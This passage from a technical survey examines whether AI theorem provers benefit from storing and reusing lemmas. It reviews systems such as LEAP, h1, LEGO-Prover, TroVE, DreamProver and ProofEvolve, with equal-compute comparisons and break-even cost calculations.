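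LEAP split this argument into seven lemmas. P1 to P3 concern products of all the roots but one. S1 to S4 concern the polynomial's coefficients, the number of roots, sums of squares, and the inequality. Sketch 2 would get the same products, up to sign, by dividing c₀ by each root. It would need new lemmas about reciprocals in place of P1 to P3, but could use S1 to S4 unchanged. If LEAP had proved S1 to S4 but failed to prove P2, it could switch to Sketch 2 and reuse those four lemmas. A system that kept each sketch in a separate branch would have to prove them again.

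LEAP solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition with Gemini 3.1 Pro, using up to two runs per problem. Its reported running times total 822 minutes, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver. The two systems use different models and settings, so this comparison is weak evidence of the graph's value.

### The effects of repair, splitting and sharing

Kung and colleagues also tested simpler versions of LEAP on the 60 olympiad-style problems in Lean-IMO-Bench. The table shows how many each version solved with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

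| Version | Basic (30) | Advanced (30) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 separate attempts | 6 | 1 |
| One attempt with up to 20 repairs | 11 | – |
| Repair and splitting, no sharing | 22 | 12 |
| Full LEAP, with sharing | 25 | 17 |

Splitting appears to help most, but the versions with splitting could also do much more work on each problem. The last two rows give a fairer comparison because they differ only in whether branches share lemmas. Sharing raised the total from 34 to 42, which is fairly good evidence that lemmas are worth keeping while a system is still working on the problem that produced them.

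Whether repair helped depended on the model. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean, solved three basic problems with 128 separate attempts but only two with a single attempt and repairs. Gemini's total rose from six to 11, probably because it was better at interpreting error messages and changing its approach.

Lean can check that a sketch is valid but not that it makes the problem easier. LEAP therefore has a language model review each sketch. Without this review, LEAP once reduced a goal to a lemma with the same content and kept repeating the step. Kung and colleagues tested the review on one problem, which LEAP solved within two runs with the review but failed to solve in eight runs without it.

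Later systems also keep a pool of lemmas. If Seed-Prover 1.5 reaches its limit on a problem, it restarts with the lemmas it has already proved. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes an AI planner instructed to reuse or generalise a lemma from the pool before adding a near-duplicate.

### A simpler loop

A strong model may not need much of this machinery. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents a prover that gives one model a Lean file, immediate error messages and optional tools for searching mathlib. If a submitted proof fails, the model summarises its progress, including useful lemma names, and continues from the same file. The system never requires the model to write a sketch or split the problem.

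They compared h1 with Goedel-Architect, which assigns separate agents to the lemmas in a dependency graph. With both systems using DeepSeek V4 Flash, h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems in one run at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47 each, but it had four runs and started from proofs in ordinary language. The next table compares h1 with the other provers, although the budgets are in different units and the benchmark grew slightly over time.

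| Prover | PutnamBench | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 56.1% | 500 days on one Google TPU chip |
| Seed-Prover, medium | 50.4% | 18 days on one Nvidia H20 chip |
| Hilbert | 70.0% | 1,840 attempts on average |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip |
| h1, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $1.08 |

With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems. Better models also helped on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral exams. h1 solved 81 of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $113 per problem, and 90 with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, at $38 per problem. Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 33 in December 2025. h1 also settled eight of 236 targets listed as open research problems.

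These results are strong evidence that the base model can matter more than a prescribed way of organising lemmas, but they don't show that lemmas are unnecessary. The model in h1 can write a lemma into its file at any time, and everything later in the file can cite it. LEAP probably needs an explicit graph partly because it handles each goal separately. Both systems keep lemmas while working on a problem, but neither result depends on lemmas stored from earlier problems.

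### The cost of proving a lemma again

Supporters of lasting libraries object that a system that discards its lemmas after each problem has to rediscover them when they are needed again. In LEAP's polynomial proof, for example, four of the seven lemmas for B hold in every commutative ring, a very general kind of number system, so they could be useful far beyond this problem. If LEAP starts a new graph for the next theorem, it may have to prove them again.

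Proving a lemma again may cost less than storing and finding it. Suppose a system stores 3,000 lemmas, and three of them are each useful ten times over the next 1,000 problems. If proving one of them again costs $2 each time, storing them avoids $60 of work. But if cleaning up and indexing the pool costs one cent per lemma, and searching it costs two cents per problem, the total cost is $50, so storage saves only $10. If a better model halves the cost of proving the lemmas, storage costs $20 more than it saves.

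This reply works best for easy lemmas. Seed-Prover's most valuable lemmas were often the hardest to prove, and a lemma that took days to find would take a lot of computation to discover again. But many of these lemmas may concern one particular function or equation and have no use elsewhere, so the case for keeping them depends on how many are both difficult and general. Even a system that keeps lemmas only until it has solved the current problem may need to manage them like a library if the proof is very long. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026 has about seven times as many lines as mathlib had that summer.

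## Can a machine tell which lemmas are worth keeping?

The three views first differ on whether a system can find useful general lemmas without people. Every formal proof establishes many intermediate facts, and people name very few of them. In 2014 the core library of the proof assistant HOL Light had 2,239 named theorems, but its kernel took about 8.9 million steps to prove them. Each step ends in a proved statement, so there was about one name for every 4,000 steps. In Flyspeck, a much larger project that formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres, the ratio was one for every 74,000. Kaliszyk and Urban (2014), in *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, counted these steps and looked for formulas to identify unnamed facts worth naming.

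A lemma may be worth keeping because it helps a prover or because mathematicians find it interesting. A machine can check whether the lemma helps by running the prover with and without it, but checking whether mathematicians find it interesting requires evidence about people.

### Formulas for a lemma's value

Kaliszyk and Urban calculated three numbers for each fact. U counts its uses, direct or indirect, in the proofs of named theorems. D counts the named theorems and axioms behind its own proof, and roughly measures how hard the fact would be to prove again. S is the number of symbols in its statement. One of their formulas is

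value = U × D / S

Suppose a fact has 10 symbols, depends on five named theorems and helps prove four others. Its value is 4 × 5 / 10 = 2. If it helped prove only one, its value would be 0.5.

Another formula measures how much a new name would simplify the dependency graph. If this fact has no name, each of the four later theorems depends directly on all five earlier ones, for a total of 20 arrows. With a name, four arrows lead to the fact and five lead from it, so the graph loses 11 arrows. In general the saving is U × D − U − D, where U and D now count distinct theorems. A fact with a single use saves nothing, much as under DreamCoder's description-length objective.

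Counting citations alone favours trivia, such as the fact in mathlib that everything equals itself. PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, gives more weight to citations from important facts:

score(i) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × (sum of score(j)/d(j))

Here N is the number of facts in the graph, the sum covers every fact j whose proof directly uses i, and d(j) is the number of facts that j directly uses. PageRank is fast even on Flyspeck's graph, but it doesn't account for the length of a statement. It also doesn't account for which lemmas the program has already chosen, so it may pick several close neighbours of one important lemma.

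A third approach scores facts by how hard they are to prove relative to their length. The formula can be D/S, or simply the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement. A fact can score well even if nobody needs it, such as the statement that a particular 50-digit number is prime.

Surprise is harder to define. One measure is surprisal, −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the statement. A statement with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. But it is easy to generate surprising statements that are worthless. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a short script that produced and verified an identity that involves the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2.

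### Mining the HOL Light library

For most of the formulas, Kaliszyk and Urban's program names the fact with the highest value, recalculates the values of the rest, and repeats this up to thousands of times. A premise selector then chooses from the enlarged library, and automatic provers get 30 seconds per attempt. On 1,954 theorems from the core library, the provers solved 58.8% with lemmas chosen by U × D / S, which combines use and difficulty, compared with 52.5% for U/S, 44.9% for D/S and 42.3% for plain PageRank.

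The gain from such lemmas is easy to overstate, because a lemma taken from the human proof of the very theorem being attempted gives the program part of the answer. With this advantage, the best 14 methods solved 76.5% of the theorems, compared with 63.1% for the best earlier methods without mined lemmas. In the strictest test, the formulas could use only proofs that came before the theorem being attempted. Kaliszyk and Urban ran this test on every tenth theorem because it took so much computation. The share solved rose from 61.7% to 64.8%, or about six extra theorems out of 195.

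On a sample of 1,796 Flyspeck theorems, the share rose from 36.4% to 44.2%. That is a relative improvement of 21%, but the new runs also had better learning methods and search strategies. Kaliszyk and Urban think mining alone would account for an improvement of 5% to 10%.

The Flyspeck results also show the utility problem. The new methods solved 28.8% of the sample with no mined lemmas, 36.8% with 60,000, and only 21.0% with all of the roughly one million candidates. The 36.8% figure has an advantage because it pools several formulas.

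The lemmas that helped were often too trivial for mathematicians to name, such as (−1) × (−1) = 1 and 1 − a + a = 1. Some theorems became provable even though their proofs used no new lemmas, because the selector had learned from the additional examples. A lemma's value to a prover therefore depends a good deal on which problems are hard for that prover.

### Theory exploration

Lemma mining can only extract facts that already occur in somebody's proof. Theory exploration starts from a few functions and looks for equations about them. QuickSpec, a tool for Haskell, builds terms from the functions and evaluates them on random inputs. If two terms give different results on the same input, they can't be equal. *Hipster* (2014) explains that the equations left after several hundred tests are probably true but still need proofs.

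Suppose the functions are `rev`, which reverses a list, and `++`, which joins two lists. The table shows six terms and their values in two tests.

| Term | xs = [1, 2], ys = [] | xs = [1, 2], ys = [3] |
|---|---|---|
| `xs` | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| `rev (rev xs)` | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| `xs ++ ys` | [1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| `rev (xs ++ ys)` | [2, 1] | [3, 2, 1] |
| `rev ys ++ rev xs` | [2, 1] | [3, 2, 1] |
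| `rev xs ++ rev ys` | [2, 1] | [2, 1, 3] |

The first test leaves two groups of three terms. The second test removes `xs ++ ys` from one group and `rev xs ++ rev ys` from the other, which leaves two equations, `rev (rev xs) = xs` and `rev (xs ++ ys) = rev ys ++ rev xs`.

The second equation is the lemma that makes the first one easy to prove. Write `x :: xs` for the list that starts with x and continues with xs. By definition, `rev (x :: xs)` is `rev xs ++ [x]`. A proof by induction assumes that `rev (rev xs) = xs` and extends this to the longer list:

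```
rev (rev (x :: xs)) = rev (rev xs ++ [x])         definition of rev
                    = rev [x] ++ rev (rev xs)     the lemma
                    = [x] ++ xs                   induction assumption
                    = x :: xs
```

Without the lemma, the proof gets stuck after the first line. The lemma's own proof needs two simpler facts, both of which QuickSpec finds: `xs ++ []` equals `xs`, and `(xs ++ ys) ++ zs` equals `xs ++ (ys ++ zs)`.

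HipSpec automates the whole process. It tries to prove QuickSpec's equations by induction, with help from an external prover, and can use each proved equation in later proofs (*Conjectures, Tests and Proofs*, 2021). Hipster does the same kind of exploration inside Isabelle and leaves to the user any equation it can't prove.

Given the right functions, HipSpec found and proved the kind of equations that people had put into Isabelle's libraries. Neither its testing nor its proving relies on examples of human lemmas, so this is good evidence that a machine can find useful general lemmas by itself. But people chose the functions, and the method suits short equations best because the number of terms grows quickly with term size.

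### Systems that set their own exercises

Some systems make up conjectures in order to practise on them. Minimo, which Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) present in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, starts with an untrained language model and the axioms of one subject. In each of five rounds it wrote 200 conjectures, tried to prove them and trained on the results. It measures how hard a conjecture is by how improbable the proof was for the current model:

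difficulty = −log P(proof)

Minimo counts the most difficult tenth of the conjectures it proves as hard and learns to write more like them. Most of its early conjectures are false or out of reach, but a failed search often proves something else. While trying to prove 2 + 1 = 0, for instance, it may prove 2 + 1 = 3. Minimo then treats the search as a successful proof of that fact. Without this relabelling, its conjectures soon became too easy.

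In group theory, the average proof of a Minimo conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Minimo also improved on 35 theorems from a logic textbook and 10 levels of a game that teaches Lean, none of which it had trained on. These results measure proving ability, but the conjectures themselves were mostly not worth keeping. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the group's identity element. Minimo never adds anything to its library, so it had few ways to make a conjecture harder other than making it longer.

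*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applies the same idea to a pretrained model that writes proofs in Lean. STP gives the model a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and asks for a related conjecture. The model then makes 32 attempts to prove it. STP uses the conjecture to train the model's conjecturing only if one to eight of the attempts succeed and the proof uses the given lemma. It also drops the 20% of remaining conjectures with the shortest proofs relative to their statements, to discourage statements that are hard only because they are messy. Finally, it gives more weight to conjectures that resemble unsolved problems in the training set. Even so, *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics.

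STP proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in its main training set, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system, which trained without new conjectures. The conjectures helped because the model could prove many of them. At one point, a version for Isabelle succeeded in only 131 of 2.5 million attempts on statements it had not yet proved, while it proved at least 47% of its conjectures. Adding the conjectures to the final training data also raised scores on miniF2F and ProofNet by two or three points.

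These results show that the conjectures are good exercises. STP doesn't store them for later proofs to cite, so we can't tell from this experiment how good they would be as lemmas. The published examples are mixed. One is that the remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1, although it is always 0. Another replaces a particular square root in a sum with a variable a. A library needs this kind of generalisation, but the conjecture unnecessarily requires a to be at most 1.

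Theoretical work has so far concentrated on how much a prover can learn through self-play. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats conjecturing as a random walk from theorems to related theorems, and shows that the prover can keep learning to prove more theorems if the walk connects them well enough.

### Mining a language model's proofs

In *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) tested whether one system's lemmas help another. Their tool, Strat2Rocq, asks a language model to prove a theorem in ordinary words, turn the steps into general lemmas, and prove those lemmas in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 4,583 lemmas from 2,394 theorems, most of them about software.

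One of the lemmas, x¹ = x, came from a proof that x² = x · x. With it, CoqHammer could prove that x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x by rewriting x as x¹ and adding the exponents in either order. The usual proof is by induction, which CoqHammer can't do. Of the extra theorems that CoqHammer proved with the mined lemmas, 43% had human proofs by induction.

Fang and colleagues split the theorems into three parts and tested CoqHammer on each part with lemmas from the other two. The lemmas raised the number of theorems it proved from 880 to 998, an increase of 13%. An agent that combined CoqHammer with the language model went from 1,401 to 1,457, although it did worse on one of the four projects. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because some lemmas came from theorems that appear later in a project than the ones being tested. Kaliszyk and Urban's strictest test excluded such lemmas.

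Strat2Rocq keeps every lemma that the model proves, with no formula for a lemma's value. It relies on CoqHammer's premise selector, which passes on the same number of facts however large the library is. This worked with a few thousand lemmas, but the Flyspeck experiment with a million suggests that it can fail at larger scales, at least with the selectors of 2014.

*A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026) extracts reusable tactics instead of lemmas from existing proofs, on the grounds that a tactic can apply more widely than a lemma, which fits only goals of a certain form.

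### What mathematicians single out

None of these experiments tested whether people would want the lemmas. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied this using three signs that people value a theorem in mathlib: the documentation lists it among a file's main results, it appears on a curated list such as "100 theorems", or its description gives it a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. The table shows how often various scores ranked a theorem with one of these signs above a theorem without it from the same field, compared with 50% for guessing.

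| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Proof length ÷ statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Length of the chain of results below it | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| Language model that sees the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| All features known once it is proved | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Those features and the language model | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

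Later use was the weakest predictor of which statements people had singled out, and adding it to the other features made no difference. This makes sense if the lemmas that support a subject are seldom the results people celebrate. Higher surprisal also lowers the combined score, as statements to which a general language model assigned low probability were less likely to have been singled out.

These high scores are for theorems that human reviewers had already accepted into mathlib. Gangloff also ran a harder test, in which a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of a valued theorem. With the trivial variants removed, a language model acting as judge put the real theorem first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. The features did worse. Without clues from the surrounding text, they picked the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared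 with 21% for chance, and they were close to chance on kinds of variant that were missing from their training data. This is a serious weakness for building a library, because much of the skill lies in stating a lemma at the right level of generality.

Definitions are even harder to judge than lemmas. Features known in advance ranked a file's main definitions above others 61% of the time, compared with 55% for the language model and 68% for ranking by later use. Gangloff suggests that a system could keep new definitions provisionally and see which ones prove useful.

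A system can also learn a measure of interest by trial and error. HR, a program from 2000 that invented mathematical concepts, rated them with simple formulas written by its developers, such as 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and improve such formulas as short programs. They scored each formula by how many of 180 items from a number theory textbook a search guided by it found within a minute. Starting from basic arithmetic, the best of HR's formulas found 8.6 items on average, and the language model's best found 22.4. When the model could also store parts of successful formulas in a library, the average was 24.0. In two other settings, the library made the final results slightly worse because the model kept returning to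 the same stored parts.

In all of this work, people's choices determine what counts as interesting. *Flood and Harvest* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. In its model, some true statements are valuable, and a generator has a perfect proof checker and is given examples from the literature. Li and colleagues prove that the checker doesn't help the generator identify which true statements are valuable. They also show that a generator may have to produce trivial statements to find valuable ones missing from the literature. Suppose the literature contains 60% of the valuable statements. In the worst cases they study, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial statements can cover at most 30% of the valuable ones. A generator that may produce infinitely many can cover 70%, even if the trivial share of its output shrinks toward zero.

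The proof is a strong argument against expecting a checker alone to judge which lemmas are worth keeping. It is a weaker argument against the view that systems can find their own abstractions, because its model leaves out what a system can learn by using a lemma. For example, Kaliszyk and Urban's provers could show that (−1) × (−1) = 1 was useful without relying on anyone's opinion of it.

### A test by adoption

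The most convincing evidence would be others adopting lemmas that a machine chose. Strat2Rocq comes close for provers, since CoqHammer used its lemmas but had no part in choosing them. A stronger test would fix the list of lemmas first, then try it on later theorems with several provers from different developers. It would also need a control, such as the same number of lemmas chosen at random from the same proofs.

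Mathlib's review process could test whether a machine can pick lemmas that are useful to people. A system would propose lemmas and definitions missing from both mathlib and the textbooks, and the maintainers would judge them alongside human proposals without knowing which were which. The number accepted would be informative, but a better measure would be how many of the accepted entries other contributors cite over the following year or two. If they cited the machine's entries about as often as the human ones, it would be hard to argue that only people can choose what goes into a library.

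## Are learned lemmas reused, and do they pay for themselves?

Counting citations over several years would be slow, but we can already check what existing systems gain from storing their own lemmas or functions. Developers usually report that these systems solve more problems than simpler ones without a library. This could happen even if the stored items were useless, because building a library takes many extra calls to a language model, and extra calls alone tend to raise scores.

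Two measurements help distinguish these explanations. One is reuse, meaning that a stored item helps solve at least two different problems. The other is an equal-compute comparison, in which every system has the same limit on total compute, including the compute used to build its library.

### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

LEGO-Prover, released in 2023, turns proofs in ordinary English into formal Isabelle proofs. It runs two kinds of process in parallel. Proof-writing processes break an English proof into steps, request lemmas that might help, and write a formal proof with some stored lemmas in the prompt. Lemma-writing processes try to prove the requested lemmas and rewrite stored ones to make them more useful for unsolved problems.

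Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined the logs released by LEGO-Prover's developers. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were in the prompts that led to successful proofs. Only one appeared word for word in two proofs, and none appeared in three. When the researchers searched for the lemmas' names instead of their full text, they found six that appeared in two proofs. They also gave each problem its own library, which makes reuse across problems impossible. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

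Mathematicians often adapt an old argument instead of citing it, and LEGO-Prover's developers said that many of its lemmas served as examples in this way. In a second study, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, therefore also measured soft reuse, which is reuse by copying an item with edits. We can write their score for how much a proof uses a lemma as

soft use = 1 − (words of the lemma that need changing or deleting) / (words in the lemma)

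The proof may contain any amount of other text between the lemma's words. If a 20-word lemma appears in a proof with four of its words changed, it scores 1 − 4/20, or 80%. Unrelated lemmas also score above zero, because all Isabelle proofs share some words and symbols. The researchers therefore compared the lemmas in LEGO-Prover's prompts with lemmas it had stored but not retrieved, and with unrelated lemmas written by people.

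The researchers ran LEGO-Prover on miniF2F with three OpenAI models. The retrieved lemmas did influence the proofs. With gpt-4o-mini, for example, 13 of 189 successful proofs contained one word for word. But no lemma appeared word for word in the proofs of two different problems in any run. The researchers also used a similarity score to look for soft use, where a proof's text resembles a lemma, and soft reuse, where the same lemma has soft use in more than one problem. Soft reuse was no more common for retrieved lemmas than for lemmas the model had not seen. When they raised the score required for soft use, soft reuse fell to zero while 30% to 40% of the solved problems still showed soft use. LEGO-Prover's lemmas apparently helped with one problem each, like many of the lemmas in Seed-Prover's temporary pool. The score would not detect a proof that borrowed a lemma's idea in different words,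 so these results don't completely rule out indirect reuse.

Building the library also took a lot of compute, which earlier comparisons had not counted. LEGO-Prover ran eight lemma-writing processes for every three that wrote proofs. The next table compares LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library. The rows can't be compared with each other, because the larger models were run on only a random part of the test set, with 50 attempts per problem instead of 100.

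| Model and share of miniF2F test set | LEGO-Prover's cost per attempt | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, all | 5.8 times | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| gpt-4o, one fifth | 5.9 times | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, one tenth | 14.2 times | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover seems to help the two stronger models when it gets the same number of attempts as Draft-Sketch-Prove, but the advantage disappears at the same cost. A library might need time to grow before it becomes useful, so the researchers also extended the Draft-Sketch-Prove runs to roughly match LEGO-Prover's full budget. LEGO-Prover still did no better with gpt-4o-mini or gpt-4o. The researchers did not run the full comparison with o3-mini because it would have cost too much.

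The library looks worse in the comparison of 17.5% with 35.9% than in the other rows. With gpt-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover already trailed Draft-Sketch-Prove when both had the same number of attempts, and it scored far below the 45.5% its developers had reported with an older model. With gpt-4o, the two systems tied. These results are good evidence that the library didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

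Berlot-Attwell and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford only small samples for the larger models and that they used price as a stand-in for computation. After the experiments with gpt-4o and o3-mini, they also found that the released code gave the lemma-writing processes the statements of all the test problems in advance. They don't know whether this helped LEGO-Prover or distracted it.

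### TroVE and the value of extra attempts

TroVE stores Python functions instead of lemmas. For each word problem in MATH, a collection of school competition problems, it has a model write 15 programs. Five don't use the library, five create a new function for it, and five use a function already in it. TroVE then gives the answer that most of the programs produced.

When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran TroVE on 3,201 problems, its final libraries contained only 15 functions. Correct solutions reused just two of these, three times in total: a test for perfect squares and a test for primes. The researchers then prevented TroVE from using its library and divided its 15 attempts between its other two methods. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested and fell slightly in geometry. They suspect that the problems in MATH are too varied for this kind of learning, and that standard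 Python packages already contain whatever the problems have in common.

TroVE's developers had reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% for the same model without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025), Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave the model without a library 15 attempts, the same number as TroVE, and its accuracy rose to 24%. They also corrected a mistake in TroVE's voting. The released code picked a winner from each group of five programs and then chose among the three winners. Counting all 15 votes together raised TroVE's accuracy from 22% to 25%. Its remaining one-point advantage was not statistically significant.

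Picking a correct answer whenever the 15 included one would have raised the scores to 44% with TroVE and 43% without a library. Better selection could therefore add up to 19 points, far more than the library did. These experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so they show little about whether a current model could build a better library.

### DreamProver's compact libraries

Xujie Si, who co-wrote both LEGO-Prover studies, later worked on *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a system that does reuse its lemmas. To build a library of Lean lemmas, it adapts DreamCoder's cycle of solving problems and improving the library. In each subject, it starts with an empty library and up to 100 training problems, and runs five cycles.

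In DreamProver's wake stage, a language model tries to prove each training theorem with the current library in its prompt. If its direct attempts fail, it splits the theorem into intermediate claims, much as Hilbert does. DreamProver collects the theorems and claims it proves.

The sleep stage turns these into general lemmas. The model describes each result in words, including its subject, its difficulty and the theorems that might help to prove it. A clustering program groups results with similar descriptions. The model then looks at each group and proposes lemmas that would help to prove its members. For instance, suppose one proof needed

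a/(b + 1) + b/(a + 1) + 1/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

and another needed the corresponding inequality with 2 in place of 1. Both are special cases of Nesbitt's inequality, a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 for positive numbers, which is one of the lemmas in DreamProver's library.

DreamProver discards a proposed lemma if its structure resembles none of the results in the group or closely matches a lemma already in the library. It must also prove a lemma before storing it. When the library is full, DreamProver removes the lemmas it has used least. The final libraries had 41 lemmas for inequalities, 75 for number theory and 39 for combinatorics. They all fit in the prompt, so DreamProver needs no premise selection.

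Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on 154 new inequalities:

| Version | Inequalities solved |
|---|---|
| Full DreamProver | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated refinement | 76 |
| One pass, without clustering | 53 |
| One-pass library with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover's | 61 |
| No library | 55 |

This is the strongest evidence so far that a prover can benefit from learned lemmas. It also shows that saving more lemmas is not enough. Without clustering and refinement, the library became so large that useful lemmas were hard to find, and DreamProver solved slightly fewer inequalities than with no library. But the comparison does not equalise compute. Zhang and colleagues give no token counts for the version without a library, so we can't tell how many more inequalities that version would have solved with the tokens DreamProver used to build its library.

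DreamProver's proofs of the test problems used 35 of its 41 lemmas for inequalities, 29 of the 75 for number theory, and 19 of the 39 for combinatorics. Zhang and colleagues call a lemma reused if it appears in at least one test proof, which is a looser standard than use in two different test problems. The 29 number theory lemmas had only 37 uses in total, so at least 21 of them were used exactly once. The 35 inequality lemmas were used more often, with 93 uses in total.

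Many of the learned lemmas are textbook theorems. The number theory library includes Fermat's little theorem and the infinitude of primes, the latter of which is already in mathlib. DreamProver may therefore help mainly by giving the model a short list of relevant known results in a convenient form. If so, its success supports good search in a shared library at least as much as it supports machines that discover their own abstractions. The study has no control that could separate these explanations, such as asking the model to list 41 useful inequalities from memory.

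### ProofEvolve on constructed and real problems

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that saves results even from proofs it never finishes. Like LEAP, it keeps alternative sketches and their intermediate claims in a graph. Whenever it proves a claim, it tries to extract a schema, a general statement that it can apply to later theorems.

ProofEvolve extracts lemmas mechanically. Suppose a proof assumes that a number n is odd and greater than 5, and establishes that n² is odd. If the proof of this claim uses only the assumption that n is odd, ProofEvolve extracts the schema "for every n, if n is odd, then n² is odd" and has the kernel check it. When a later goal matches the schema's conclusion, ProofEvolve can apply the schema, and any assumption it can't immediately prove becomes a new goal. This method removes unnecessary assumptions but does not search for a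 broader concept. It would not produce the general rule from a proof that 7² is odd, whereas DreamProver's language model might.

Ye and colleagues first tested the library on artificial families of theorems, in which later theorems are built from lemmas established by earlier ones. ProofEvolve proved 19.8% of these theorems when its library could grow and 7.3% when the researchers emptied the library before each theorem. This shows that the system can reuse its own results when later theorems depend on them.

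The second test used real competition-style theorems from the Lean Workbook collection. After removing duplicates, the researchers had a language model attempt 9,584 theorems once each, and the 5,546 proofs that Lean accepted became the library. They set aside another 1,000 theorems for testing, then removed 256 that looked too similar to something in the library. For each of the remaining 744, the model saw eight related proofs from the library and made one attempt. It solved 53.4%, compared with 49.5% with no examples and 49.6% with eight random proofs from the library. Since random proofs made almost no difference, the gain came from choosing relevant ones. Showing 64 related proofs raised the score to 54.8%.

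The library multiplied the number of solved theorems by 2.7 in the artificial families but only by 1.08 on Lean Workbook. The researchers had guaranteed that earlier lemmas would be useful later in the artificial families, so the Lean Workbook result is a better guide to the benefit on typical competition problems, which seems fairly small.

However, part of the gap may come from the set-up. In the artificial families, ProofEvolve could apply stored results directly and search for a proof as usual. On Lean Workbook, the researchers switched off its search and used the stored proofs only as examples, so this test measured soft reuse. Removing near-duplicates was necessary for a fair test, but it also made reuse harder. A company verifying many almost identical programs would want its prover to exploit the similarity.

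In the paper's main comparison, ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8% of problems across three competition benchmarks, compared with 50.5% for LEAP and 45.9% for Hilbert, using the same model and matched budgets. Without schemas, it solved 14 of 60 problems on one benchmark instead of 32. Removing schemas also prevents reuse within a single problem, so this drop doesn't measure how much earlier problems contributed.

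### How many theorems a library needs

A library pays for itself once the savings on later theorems exceed the cost of building it:

break-even number = building cost / (cost per theorem without the library − cost per theorem with it)

Zhang and colleagues report that DreamProver uses 48% fewer output tokens than Hilbert, but this figure excludes the tokens used to build its libraries, which they report in an appendix. For inequalities, training used about 0.29 million output tokens per problem, or 29 million for 100 problems. DreamProver then used 0.51 million per test theorem and Hilbert used 0.73 million, a saving of 0.22 million. At that rate, DreamProver would have to be run on about 132 theorems (29 / 0.22) to save as many tokens as training used. The following table repeats the calculation for the other subjects, in millions of output tokens and assuming 100 training problems in each.

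| Subject | Building cost | Hilbert, per theorem | DreamProver, per theorem | Break-even number | Theorems in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 29 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 132 | 154 |
| Number theory | 44 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 92 | 106 |
| Combinatorics | 22 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 85 | 43 |

The combinatorics library therefore took more tokens to build than it saved, while the other two saved only slightly more than they took. Across all three tests, DreamProver used about 258 million tokens, including training, and Hilbert used 259 million. The inequality figure is also uncertain, because the paper's separate results for its three inequality benchmarks average 0.57 million tokens per theorem, not 0.51 million, which would raise the break-even number to about 175.

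The same figures can also be read in DreamProver's favour, because it solved 167 theorems and Hilbert solved 122 with almost the same total number of tokens. Hilbert is a strong prover without a lasting library, so this is a rough comparison at equal compute. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the library may not explain the whole difference. If DreamProver had 1,000 inequalities to prove, building the library would add only 0.03 million tokens per inequality, and the total saving would be about 26%.

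*VeriBase* reports that its general library, built from 4,191 programming tasks, cost about $431, and a smaller library for the Verina benchmark cost another $11. With both libraries, the average cost per Verina task fell from $1.20 to $0.81 for GLM 5.2, so the libraries would pay for themselves after about 1,100 tasks. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the average rose from $0.07 to $0.10, so the libraries would never pay for themselves through lower running costs.

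The libraries helped both models solve more tasks. Across three benchmarks and three models, the average success rate rose from 63.0% to 73.0% with the general library, and to 78.5% when a benchmark-specific library was added. A developer might pay a few cents more per task for that improvement. As with DreamProver, though, the fairest comparison would also give the system without a library the budget used to build the libraries.

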